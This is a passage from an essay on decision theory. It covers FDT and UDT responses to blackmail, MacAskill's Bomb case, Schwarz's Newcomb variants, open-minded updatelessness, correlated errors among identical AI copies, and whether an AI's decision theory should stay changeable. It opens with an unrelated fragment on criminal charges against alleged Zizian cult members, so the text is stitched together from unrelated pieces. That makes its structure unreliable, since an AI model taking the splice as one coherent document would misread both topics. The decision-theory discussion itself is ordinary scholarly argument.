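- **Maryland:** LaSota, Zajko and a third member face state drug, gun and trespassing charges, and in February their trial was due to begin in June. LaSota also faces a separate federal gun charge. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported on November 12 that she would represent herself in that case, which was still pending.

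Defenders of TDT and FDT reply that it is a misreading to think these theories require resistance at any cost. Under these theories, an agent should compare the results of different policies, and refusing is better only if it prevents enough threats. Police officers and landlords usually enforce rules without predicting how a particular person will respond. They also often have their own reasons to follow through, so many of their demands are warnings in Parfit's sense.

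The theories do not rule out retaliation. An FDT agent could commit to retaliating if this would deter enough attacks and its own values allowed it. But it would have to count the cases in which deterrence failed, including the harm to everyone it cares about.

This reply defends the formula but doesn't remove the practical danger. Under these theories, the agent has to estimate for herself how often refusing will prevent a threat. If she wrongly believes that opponents can read her intentions and will back down, she may calculate correctly and still conclude that she should never yield.

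## When the chosen policy turns out to be wrong

An agent who follows UDT or FDT keeps to her policy even when she can see that it will hurt her. Critics argue that this makes her far too sure of a single decision. She may have to act against what she can plainly see or follow a plan based on early mistakes, and any other machines running the same computation will make the same error.

### A bomb in an open box

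MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains the best-known example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The Left box holds a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. The Right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her to find out which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor's failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. The predictor left a note explaining that the bomb is there because the forecast was that she would take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never meet another predictor.

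CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left and dies. To see why, suppose that her life is worth $10 million to her. Before the forecast, the two policies have these expected costs:

Take Left on seeing a bomb: 10⁻²⁴ × 10,000,000 = 10⁻¹⁷ dollars

Take Right on seeing a bomb: almost exactly 100 dollars

If 8 billion people each faced this choice once and followed FDT, they would save about $800 billion in total. The chance that any of them would burn is less than one in a hundred trillion.

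MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls "Guaranteed Payoffs", under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the best outcome. He expects some readers to reply that nobody should be completely certain, and answers that a similar principle would cover near certainty.

Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, defended FDT's choice in comments on the post. He argued that taking Left is best given the probabilities the problem specifies. He compared the critic to a gambler who accepts a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. He added that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a procedure that puts agents into it, and should score agents on every outcome the procedure could produce.

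MacAskill thought this standard gave silly results in ordinary life. Under it, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus would have to keep eating avocado even after tasting both and finding that she prefers hummus. Demski replied that the best policy to choose in advance is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer. This answers the sandwich case, but I think the comparison with the gambler is incomplete, because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the agent in front of the bomb can still walk away for $100.

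*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) defends taking Left differently, as an act of loyalty to one's past self. The post leaves open whether a real person could keep such a commitment when her life depended on breaking it. MacAskill would instead use CDT to judge acts and dispositions separately. Becoming a person who refuses blackmail may be right, for example, even though a particular refusal is wrong.

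Wei Dai noticed that the original story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty Left box, she would have taken it. The real agent then sees a bomb only because the predictor made a mistake, and UDT recommends Right. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the real agent can't tell whether she is real or simulated. A selfish person would still take Right, since she would burn if she is real and is about to end anyway if she is simulated. UDT can't use this reasoning, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world and not to being a particular person in them. Dai accepted that this is a problem for a theory meant for humans, but saw no reason to build an AI with such selfish values.

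### Doubting the story

One reader of MacAskill's post remarked that an agent who sees the bomb has probably been misinformed about the predictor. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* similarly warns that anyone who met this situation in real life should wonder whether she had gone crazy. Neal holds that a decision theory should work for actual problems without fantastic elements. By that standard, Bomb is weak evidence against FDT, because nobody could check a failure rate of one in a trillion trillion.

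But a little doubt doesn't always save the agent. Suppose that, before looking, she thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that somebody puts bombs in Left boxes regardless of any forecast. This adds 0.000001 × $10,000,000 = $10 to the expected cost of taking Left, which is still less than the $100 cost of taking Right. Now she sees the bomb. Given that she is someone who takes Left, an indiscriminate bomber is a million trillion times more likely than a forecasting error. She can be almost certain that her choice never affected the box, but UDT still recommends Left because it uses the probabilities from before she looked. It would recommend Right only if she had originally put the chance of such a bomber above about one in 100,000.

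### Schwarz's cases

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes the same complaint about a case of blackmail. A blackmailer demands $1 to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin a man. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely reliably, and the man is certain he will never be in such a situation again. FDT may tell him to refuse, since people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because by now "not being blackmailed isn't on the table".

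A reader objected that FDT would recommend paying such a small sum if the blackmailer made enough mistakes. If ruin would cost the man $1,000,000, then by the formula from the previous section, refusing is better only when the blackmailer is right more than 99.9999% of the time. Schwarz answered that a blackmailer that accurate is possible, and that FDT would then give the wrong advice.

dxu, the commenter who discussed self-modifying CDT systems, defended refusal in another way. The man in the story may exist only in the blackmailer's forecast, and his decision about paying determines whether he does. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. As with Bomb, the two sides agree about how often each kind of person gets into trouble and disagree about whether this matters to someone already in it.

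Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a later case, "Newcomb's Revenge", that doesn't depend on what the agent can see. The boxes look the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the predictor fills the opaque one only if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so people who would one-box in the original get $1,000 and people who would two-box get $1,001,000.

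Yudkowsky and Soares could call this unfair, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no important difference, since each predictor rewards a disposition. A reader answered that people often reward others for being trustworthy, while nobody punishes one-boxers. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so everyday trust may not be a Newcomb problem.

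A UDT agent can include both predictors in her prior. If the predictors never err, one-boxing in the original problem is the better policy as long as the chance of meeting the vengeful predictor instead is below about 49.97%. Newcomb's Revenge therefore doesn't refute UDT, but the agent does need reasonable beliefs about problems she may never face.

### When the prior is wrong

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, show how a gap in those beliefs can lead to a crash in a game of Chicken. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first but foresees her reply. She gets 0 if he swerves and she goes straight, loses 1 if she swerves to avoid him, and loses 10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that she would go straight whatever he does, but a "crazy" one always goes straight.

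If c is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, Alice compares:

Never swerve: −10 × c

Swerve if the predictor goes straight: −1

She should never swerve if c is below 1/10. But if she never thought of crazy predictors, her prior leaves them out, and she will crash into the first one she meets if she keeps strictly to her original policy. If half of all predictors were in fact crazy, this policy would lose an average of 5 points, while swerving would lose 1.

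An updateless agent can plan to learn from crashes, just as Dai's agent learned from the balls in the urn. But she can plan only for possibilities she has thought of, and she may have given some of them far too little weight.

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, argues that this problem has no general solution. He imagines counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi in place of the coin. An agent who doesn't know whether the digit is even or odd would benefit, on average, from committing to pay. She loses this benefit if she works out the digit and lets her choice depend on it. But she might need the digit for something else, and most facts are useful in ways that are hard to foresee.

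Soto points out that an updateless agent can't safely avoid relying on her prior by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on what she has learned, other agents can take advantage of her as they would of anyone who updates. If it doesn't, she is relying on her prior again. She therefore has to settle in advance which facts may change her behaviour, when she knows least about them, and she is poorly placed to do this if she has thought about commitment races for only a few seconds.

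She also has no neutral rule for deciding what to learn, because whether learning something is worthwhile depends on what she already believes. Two updateless agents with different priors will let different facts influence them and may adopt clashing policies, as in Kokotajlo's story of two AI systems with different ideas of fairness.

### Objections to Soto's argument

Yudkowsky replied that a rational agent should never be afraid of information. He said that an updateless agent learns by reacting to each fact as her past self would have wanted, so she never has to stay ignorant. Soto agreed. He said that his talk of agents who were "scared" to learn was partly caricature, but that the past self may have wanted the wrong reaction.

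Another commenter pointed out that an updateless agent can always adopt updating as her policy. Soto agreed, but replied that the agent uses her prior to make that choice and can't later change her mind about which way of updating is best.

A third suggestion was to update on the results of calculations but not on observations. This agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so she wouldn't rush into commitments for fear of what she might work out. The commenter admitted the agent would lose money in games like the one with the digit of pi, but doubted such games were common. Soto thought bargaining between AI systems could often have the same structure. He also questioned whether there is a sharp line between calculation and observation.

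Several people hoped that superintelligent systems would find a way to coordinate that humans have missed. Soto replied that some tasks get harder as the players improve. A sufficiently good Go program can beat a human, but improving the program doesn't make it easier for it to beat a copy of itself. More capable agents may find better ways both to cooperate and to cheat. He gave less than a 50% chance that most superintelligent systems would converge on one form of updatelessness, or easily avoid commitment races.

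I think Soto is right that no rule works for every prior, but this doesn't show how often sensible priors fail. One commenter pointed out that a commitment gives an advantage only over agents who can predict it, and that an agent can make her choice hard to predict, for instance by basing it on random numbers or obscure details of her past. If accurate prediction is rare, then ignoring evidence rarely helps, and an agent with a sensible prior would mostly update on the evidence as usual.

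Another difficulty is that the agent may not know whether she faces a predictor. MacAskill imagines a physical process that makes people likely to one-box and also puts money in the box. FDT treats this as only a statistical regularity and recommends two-boxing. But if another agent observes the process and then fills the box, FDT presumably recommends one-boxing. There are intermediate cases in which the agent filling the box understands less and less of what it is doing, so at some point a tiny change reverses FDT's advice.

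Demski answered that every theory has thresholds, since an act worth 1 beats an act worth 0.999. But acts near an ordinary threshold are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. If FDT treats the process either fully as a predictor or not at all, the calculated advantage jumps from $1,000 for two-boxing to nearly $1,000,000 for one-boxing. An agent can smooth out this jump by giving each classification a probability, but she has to get those probabilities roughly right.

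### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose that 1,000 agents each face a decision and each has a 1% chance of choosing wrongly. If their errors are independent, about ten will be wrong, usually between 4 and 17. If they are perfect copies with the same information, they will all choose the same way, so there is a 99% chance that none will be wrong and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will be.

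The table also includes an intermediate case, in which a shared flaw has a 0.5% chance of misleading everyone and each agent otherwise has a 0.5% chance of making her own mistake.

| Agents | Expected errors | Chance of no errors | Chance that all 1,000 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | About 1 in 23,000 | Practically zero |
| Partly alike | About 10 | About 1 in 150 | 1 in 200 |
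| Perfect copies | 10 | 99 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If each error does the same harm regardless of how many others occur, the expected harm is the same in every row. If society can repair ten failures but not a thousand, independent agents are much safer. But if a single error would be a catastrophe, perfect copies are safer, because independent agents would almost certainly produce at least one.

Copies share their errors whichever decision theory they follow. In fact, TDT can make them more careful. Suppose that each agent can take an action that gains 1 unit if her judgement is correct, and that more than 100 failures would cause a collapse costing 1,000,000 units. All the agents want the best total result. A CDT copy reasons that the others will either all fail or all succeed, so her own action can't make the difference between collapse and safety. She expects to gain 0.99 units and goes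 ahead. A TDT copy counts the decision for all 1,000:

1,000 × 0.99 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −9,010

She holds back only because she allows for a 1% chance that her judgement is wrong. TDT's procedure has no step for working out how much she should doubt her own reasoning, and a copy who was certain of it would go ahead, along with all the others.

Copies are also poor at checking each other. If three independent agents vote and each is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If the three are perfect copies, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, and their agreement may give the people relying on them false confidence.

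A reader of *On Functional Decision Theory* raised a related puzzle about an aircraft steered by majority vote among three identical autopilots, which protects it if a cosmic ray damages one of them. Each autopilot can work out that the other two will agree and would outvote it if it disagreed. If it follows CDT, every command it could give seems to have the same result, so it has no reason to steer correctly. Schwarz agreed that it is somewhat intuitive for each autopilot to reason as if it controlled the plane, which EDT supports and CDT does not.

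The reader thought FDT might do even worse. An FDT autopilot that considers turning left might have to suppose that it had also turned left in similar moments earlier in the flight, which would contradict its instruments. Schwarz shared the worry but wanted a simple example that would confirm it. He suggested designing each autopilot to decide as though the others weren't there. That would let the aircraft fly, but the vote still wouldn't protect against a flaw in the program that all three run.

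Using varied designs would make shared errors less likely, but it would also weaken the correlation that lets copies cooperate.

### Spreading confidence over several theories

An agent who isn't sure which decision theory is correct could give each one a probability and weight its recommendation by how much is at stake according to that theory. The table shows the result for an agent who is 90% confident in FDT and 10% confident in CDT. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, and the blackmailer is never wrong.

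| Case | Stake according to CDT | Stake according to FDT | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes are better by $1,000 | One box is better by $979,000 | Takes one box |
| Bomb, with her life worth $10 million | Right is better by nearly $10 million | Left is better by $100 | Takes Right |
| Blackmail for $1,000, with $1,000,000 to lose | Paying is better by $999,000 | Refusing is better by $1,000 | Pays |

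An agent who weighs both FDT and CDT gets rich in Newcomb's problem and survives Bomb. Any confidence in CDT above about one in 100,000 keeps her from taking the bomb. But she loses FDT's protection against blackmail. A blackmailer who knows how she weighs the theories will threaten her, and she will pay even if she gives CDT only a 1% chance of being right.

The method also needs a common scale, and it isn't clear that there is one. CDT's figures describe what an act would achieve now, while FDT's are averages from before the agent saw anything. The theory that assigns higher stakes can determine her choice even if she thinks it is probably wrong. If 1,000 copies of her faced the same blackmail and she cared about their total losses, FDT's stake would rise from $1,000 to $1,000,000, and she would refuse to pay. Her choice would then depend largely on how many copies she believed she had.

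### Updating on some matters only

Macé and colleagues propose that an updateless agent should revise her prior when she thinks of a possibility she had missed. She asks what probability she should have given it at the start, then follows the best policy still available to her under the revised prior. They call this being open-minded. When Alice sees the predictor go straight, she realizes that he may be crazy. If she decides she should have given this a probability of 1/2, never swerving is worth −5, so she swerves and loses only 1.

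This change of mind lets others exploit her. A normal predictor who foresees it will go straight to make her think of the crazy predictor and swerve. She then loses 1, even though the predictor would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

Macé and colleagues also consider an agent who revises her policy only when doing so wouldn't make her exploitable. This agent never swerves, even after concluding that she should have planned to. They show that no version can always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best by the revised prior. They prefer the version that can be exploited, because the other gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

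*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) also supports this approach. It begins with a counterfactual mugging that repeats on a single coin toss. An agent who always follows her original prior would keep paying $100 for a toss she already knows went against her, and would lose $100,000 after 1,000 requests. Open-mindedness lets her reconsider if she finds that her prior left out something important. But she still has to distinguish a possibility she overlooked from one she had considered and planned for, and someone who wants her money has an incentive to blur the difference.

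### Leaving the choice of theory open

An agent could also delay committing permanently to any theory. MacAskill points out that the best theory to follow depends on what the world is like. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his child to follow any other theory. He adds that no human brain could constantly do the calculations these theories require, so people do better with rough rules.

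Waiting increases the expected loss if a predictor is already watching. Suppose Parfit's hitchhiker is equally likely to settle on a theory under which she pays and one under which she doesn't, and the driver can tell which with 99% accuracy. Using the earlier figures, her expected loss is (10,990 + 990,000) / 2, or about $500,000. If she had already settled on paying, it would have been $10,990.

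If an AI system's decision theory can still be changed, its developers can correct it more easily, but other people can influence it too. The experiment with Kimi showed that training on a simple game can move a model towards CDT, and a blackmailer would gain if the systems he planned to threaten moved the same way. A developer could limit who may change the system's theory and on what grounds, but would have to commit to those limits before anyone knew which changes the system would need.
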